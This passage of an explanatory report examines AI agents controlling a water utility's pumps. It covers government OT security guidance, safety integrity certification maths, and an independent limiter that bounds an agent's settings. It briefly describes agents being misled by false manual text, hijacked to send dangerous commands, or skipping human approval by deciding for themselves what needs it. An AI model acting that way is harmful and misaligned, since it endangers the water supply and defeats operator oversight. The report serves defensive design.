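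Updating a controller takes a long time because the manufacturer may have to approve the update first, and installing it may mean stopping the pump. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a post from a consultancy that advises infrastructure companies, points out that operators have never been able to patch control systems fast enough to keep up with attackers. The utility might update the model behind its agent every few months while the controllers that the agent commands keep the same known weaknesses for years.

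Errors can spread between stations because the pumps share pipes, so a wrong speed at one station changes the pressure at its neighbours. They can also spread because the agent applies the same reasoning everywhere. One false sentence in a manual could lead it to change the settings of every pump of that model within minutes. When the same sentence led to forty needless work orders, the utility had days to cancel most of them. An agent that reviewed the settings of 30 pumps every five minutes would make about 60,000 decisions a week, compared with 200 work orders now, and no operator could check them all.

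### Advising, acting in the office and controlling a process

How much these problems matter depends on what the agent does with its conclusions:

| Role | Example | How an error reaches the equipment | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a lower pump speed | An operator accepts bad advice | The operator's judgement |
| Acts on office systems | Issues a work order | A crew carries out a bad order | Checks in the work-order system, and the crew |
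| Controls a process | Changes the pump speed | Directly, within seconds | Automatic limits |

The utility's agent already has the first two roles. EmberAI, which the OT security company Dragos launched in June 2026, is a commercial example of the first. According to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), analysts can ask it about equipment, weaknesses and network activity in ordinary language, and they still make the final decision.

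Advice from an AI system can still do harm. Security agencies from seven countries warn of this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with its partners in December 2025. Staff who rely on an AI system may miss whatever it misses, and they gradually lose the skill of running the plant by hand. False alarms tire them and can cause needless shutdowns.

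The agencies locate AI systems on the Purdue model, a common map of industrial networks. Level 0 contains sensors and motors, level 1 local controllers, level 2 the supervision of one process and level 3 the supervision of a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data that the operator has exported from the plant. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

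CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant. The utility's agent can do all its current work this way. To change a pump speed, it would need a path into the plant, which an attacker who took over the agent could also use.

### NIST's plan for a critical infrastructure profile

NIST has begun writing a version of its AI Risk Management Framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure operators. In *Concept Note*, a two-page outline dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile would point operators to risk management practices and help them give developers and suppliers requirements they can act on.

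The note lists eight examples of AI in critical infrastructure, each with a feature that would make it more trustworthy. The only one that it calls an agent handles cybersecurity incidents autonomously, within guardrails that somebody has tested and validated. Several others could be agents or contain them:

- plant monitoring systems, hardened against hostile input, with an alert when conditions leave the range that engineers verified
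- diagnostic assistants that give traceable reasons for their recommendations
- robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers
- optimisation systems that degrade gracefully under adverse conditions and alert human supervisors

Sheh and Stanley name four stringent requirements of the sector: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour means the same input always produces the same output. Graceful degradation means a system loses its functions a few at a time. If one station's sensors failed, for example, the agent would leave that station alone and carry on with the others. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the equipment in a safe condition. For a pump, this may mean running at a fixed speed, since stopping could be more dangerous.

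A language model is poorly suited to the first requirement because its answers vary from run to run. Making it deterministic would not be enough, since it could give the same dangerous answer every time. The robot example suggests a better arrangement, in which a flexible AI system decides where the machine goes and a separate deterministic controller stops it before it hits anyone.

NIST's concept note sets no numerical requirements. In it, NIST asks for suggestions on almost everything, including which existing rules the profile should match. In June, NIST's framework page still had only the concept note, and no draft appears to have been published since.

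### What existing guidance and rules ask for

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this for itself could avoid the check. Until standards mature, the agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

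Read literally, this advice rules out letting an agent control pumps, and it may also rule out some of the utility's present work orders, such as one that shuts down a station's only pump. The December guidance is less restrictive. It recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop, adding safety thresholds, and ensuring that every process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Sheh and Stanley, by contrast, want the NIST profile to give operators more confidence to deploy agents. All of these documents are voluntary, and the utility can satisfy most of them by letting the agent make decisions about efficiency but not about safety.

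The older OT rules still apply to the network around the agent. NIST is revising SP 800-82, its general guide to OT security, partly because threats have changed, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). The agency released a full draft of revision 4 on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which announced the draft, lists main changes that include an introduction to water and wastewater systems, more advice on keeping an inventory of equipment, and a structure based on the Cybersecurity Framework. AI is not among the listed changes. The guide should help the utility protect its pump controllers from intruders, but it will probably help less in deciding what an authorised agent may tell those controllers to do.

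Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, an operator divides its systems into *zones* with similar security needs and controls the *conduits*, or communication paths, between them. A utility could put an AI agent in an office zone and its pump controllers in a control zone. If the agent were allowed to control the pumps, the conduit could carry only a speed setting for each pump, so a hijacked agent could send a bad speed but not a malicious program.

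The series also grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Security level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, level 2 a deliberate attack with simple means and general skills, level 3 an attacker with sophisticated means and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 one who also has extensive resources. AI may give level 2 attackers some of the knowledge that defines level 3. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security specialists say that attacking OT used to require expertise that deterred many hackers, and that AI now supplies it. A utility that chose level 2 because few local attackers understood pump controllers should reconsider that choice.

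The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) for the power grid, and companies that break them can face fines. For their more important systems, grid companies have to assess new security patches at least every 35 days. They can then install a patch or write a plan for containing the weakness, which is a sensible option for equipment that can't be stopped at short notice. They also have to authorise changes to the software on those systems, which would be very hard if a vendor replaced the model inside a control agent without telling them.

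Most agents rely on a cloud-hosted model, and the rules for this are less settled. On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published 244 pages of voluntary guidance on using cloud services in OT. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* praises the guidance as thorough but notes that its body text mentions NERC CIP only once, in relation to incident reports, and that it does not resolve the compliance questions about cloud services. The guidance usefully includes a formal decision on whether to proceed at all, with "no change" as a legitimate result. NERC's rules do not cover water, so the utility would have to adopt similar duties voluntarily or by contract.

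### Why testing cannot show that the agent is safe enough

Functional safety standards limit how often a control system may fail dangerously, which none of these security rules does. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing at the right moment, such as a valve closing when the pressure gets too high. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures for equipment that works continuously.

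Suppose the utility wanted to show by operating experience alone that its agent causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−λT)

As with the work orders, this chance has to be at most 0.05 for 95% confidence, so

*T* ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ at one per million hours, *T* comes to 2,995,732 hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the agent would have to run for 342 years without a single dangerous failure. The same calculation for the other levels gives the following results:

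| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | About 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | About 34,000 years |

The vendor could try to shorten the testing time by pooling experience. If 342 utilities ran identical agents in similar conditions, they would together accumulate the operating hours needed for SIL 2 in a year. But the model, prompt and tools would have to stay unchanged for that year, and the agents' failures would have to be independent. A fault that appears only during a severe drought could go unnoticed at all 342 utilities and then affect most of them in the same week. A simulator running at 100 times normal speed would need about three and a half years, but it would include only the kinds of trouble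 its designers had thought of.

Frequent updates make the evidence much weaker. If the vendor replaced the model every six months, a single agent would run for at most about 4,400 hours on each version. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, the record would show only that such failures happen less than once in about 1,460 hours, or two months.

Makers of ordinary safety equipment calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and design it so that most faults lead to a safe state. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). These methods assume that somebody specified what the program should do and can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behaviour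 comes from training. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no sufficient methods are yet known. A large language model in charge of a safety function would be hard to place in any class but the third. Under the report, an AI system needs far less proof if engineers have separated it well enough that it has no influence on the safety function. The report contains guidance but no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a more formal specification, TS 22440. In December 2025, CISA and its partners found that most international AI standards still suited office systems better than operational technology (OT).

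### A simple limiter around the agent

Engineers can avoid the 342 years by separating the agent from the pump with a small independent device called a limiter. The limiter reads its own pressure sensor, compares each requested setting with a few fixed limits, and blocks or corrects any setting outside them. The engineers then certify the limiter but not the agent.

The argument holds even if the agent requests a dangerous setting every second of every day. Those settings can cause an accident only if the limiter fails, so the rate of such accidents cannot exceed the rate of dangerous limiter failures. If engineers can show that the limiter fails less than once in a million hours, the pump meets the target whatever the agent does. Because the safety case does not depend on the model, the vendor can also replace the model without invalidating it.

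Showing this is feasible for a limiter because the device is simple. It might have five rules and a dozen inputs, and engineers can test every rule just inside and just outside its limit. It contains no language model, so a false sentence in a manual does not affect it. It resembles the provable guardrail that Wu and colleagues designed, but it has its own sensor and does not depend on the agent's description of the plant.

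It is safer for the utility to assume the worst about the agent from the start than to rely partly on its good behaviour and buy a cheaper limiter. To show that the agent makes a dangerous request less than once a year, the utility would need three years without one. Even then, an attacker who hijacked the agent could make hundreds of dangerous requests in an afternoon.

A limiter can break without anybody noticing, because it does nothing visible while the agent behaves well. If hidden failures occur once in a million hours and staff test the limiter once a year, a broken limiter will go undetected for half a year on average. The chance that it is out of action at any given moment is therefore about

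(1 / 1,000,000) × (8,766 / 2) ≈ 0.4%

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.04%. Testing means requesting a forbidden setting under controlled conditions and confirming that the limiter blocks it.

### If the utility's agent could change pump settings

For one pumping station, the utility's engineers might choose the following limits. The numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on the pipes.

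| Limit | Reason | What the limiter does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed between 60% and 95% of the maximum | Too slow starves the district, too fast strains the pipes | Sends the nearest permitted speed |
| Speed changes by no more than 2 percentage points a minute | Sudden changes cause pressure waves | Slows the change down |
| Outlet pressure between 3 and 6 bar | Low pressure lets in dirty water, high pressure bursts mains | Ignores the agent and returns control to the local controller |
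| At least one pump running | The district needs water | Refuses the order to stop |
| A valid instruction at least every 24 hours | The agent or the network may have failed | Returns the pump to its old fixed schedule |

The last rule is a fail-safe that returns the station to the schedule it followed before the utility had an agent if the vendor's cloud service goes down. The agent must have no way to alter the limits, so the engineers could require someone to turn a key at the station before the limiter accepts new ones. The limiter also needs its own power supply and sensor. If it shared a sensor with the agent, one loose cable could give both false readings.

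These five rules don't cover everything. An agent that followed them could still run the storage tank nearly empty every night, leaving no reserve for a fire, or start and stop a second pump so often that its motor burned out. The engineers would need a rule for each of these hazards, and they will identify them only by working through what could go wrong at that station. A certificate for the limiter shows that it enforces its rules but doesn't show that the set of rules is complete.

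The limiter also makes human approval practical. An operator can't approve a new speed every five minutes, but the agent could propose a schedule for all 30 pumps each morning, and an operator could compare it with the previous day's and approve it in ten minutes. The local controllers would then carry out the schedule and handle events that need a response within seconds, such as a pump trip, when a language model's reply can arrive too late. The utility might save less than it would with constant adjustment, but it could meet the agencies' request for a human in the loop with a meaningful review.

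The utility should still introduce the agent gradually, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. The agent could first write schedules that nobody carries out, so that engineers can count how many would have hit a limit. It could then run one station that has a standby pump and a full tank nearby. Once the agent is in charge, each activation of the limiter is a warning. If the limiter activated twice in the first month and thirty times in the second, the utility should take the agent off the pumps and find out why, even if no customer had noticed anything.

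With this arrangement, the agent itself has to pass a much easier test. The utility needs to know that the agent saves electricity and rarely reaches the limits, and a few months of operation can show both.

### What AI already does in plants

AI systems have controlled industrial processes for years, though the best-known examples are not language models. In 2018 Google described a machine-learning system that controlled the cooling of its data centres. Every five minutes it used readings from thousands of sensors to choose settings, and the local control system checked those settings against safety limits before applying them. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a learning system had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Both systems had a narrow task that engineers could describe in numbers, and neither read documents such as manuals, so false statements in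 those documents could not affect them.

It is harder to tell how far language-model agents have followed. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain, who runs the British security company e2e-assure, describes the adoption of AI in industrial and critical infrastructure as limited. But *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring it. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Both can be right if adoption started low and is now rising fast, but neither says how many agents can move equipment.

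Incidents also need to be sorted by cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes failures of the AI systems that operators install from attacks in which outsiders use AI. Recent public evidence is mostly about attacks. In 2026 intruders attacked hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the office network. Such attacks don't need AI, but AI lets an attacker try more targets in a day.

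On 30 November CISA issued an alert about five tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. According to Ampyx Cyber, CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving them, some in critical infrastructure. The agency found that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods or the weaknesses they exploit. In one case that Google's investigators described, an agent tested 27 permissions in a cloud account in 23 seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise judged that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. This judgement seems to conflict with the claim that AI gives attackers the OT expertise they lack, but it covers attacks across many sectors, and specialised attacks on plants may be different.

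The internet research company Censys counted 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet, and Ampyx Cyber concludes that operators should remove such exposure before trying to patch faster. A utility that connected its pump controllers directly to an agent in a vendor's cloud would add to that number.

### The case for AI-assisted defence

Operators also want to use AI for defence. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 technology, security and financial companies asked governments and AI developers to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI models. Such access could help because an attacker's agent can try dozens of ways into a network before a person has read the first alarm, and a small utility may have nobody on the night shift who understands network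 traffic.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-assisted defence in operational technology (OT), and continuing to operate during a disruption. The coalition is an industry group whose founders include Claroty, Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, all of which sell OT security products. Its members would gain from more public money for such products, so its advice on what to buy deserves more caution than its account of the problems.

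As with the pump agent, operators have to decide what a defence agent may do without approval. Suppose an agent examines 100,000 network events a day, of which one in a million belongs to a real attack. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten days, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If the agent only advises, an analyst has to review the false alarms. If it disconnects a pump controller at each alarm, it could do more damage than most attacks. This is why CISA and its partners want operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real incidents occur.

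The utility can still let a defence agent act quickly where a mistake would do little harm. The agent could lock an office account or cut the link between the office and the plant without asking, as long as the pumps keep running on their local controllers. Any action inside the plant would need an operator's approval. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended similar precautions for defence agents, including live monitoring, records of their actions and a way to halt them. It also recommended giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

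Strand raises a more basic objection in comments that The IT Nerd (2026) published under the title *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. He thinks the coalition's advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and that people who write such advice often don't know what an old plant looks like. A utility can't easily replace unsupported equipment without interrupting the water supply. He is right about replacement and often about isolation. His objection has less force against the advice to change default passwords, which were among the weaknesses in the attacks on water systems.

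The coalition's strongest point is a finding its report cites from a SANS Institute survey, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The agencies' guidance treats manual operation as the last fallback, both for a failed agent and for an attack. An agent that runs the pumps well will leave operators with less practice at running them by hand. Before the utility lets its agent change a pump setting, its crews should run the station by hand for three days, and they should repeat the exercise every year.
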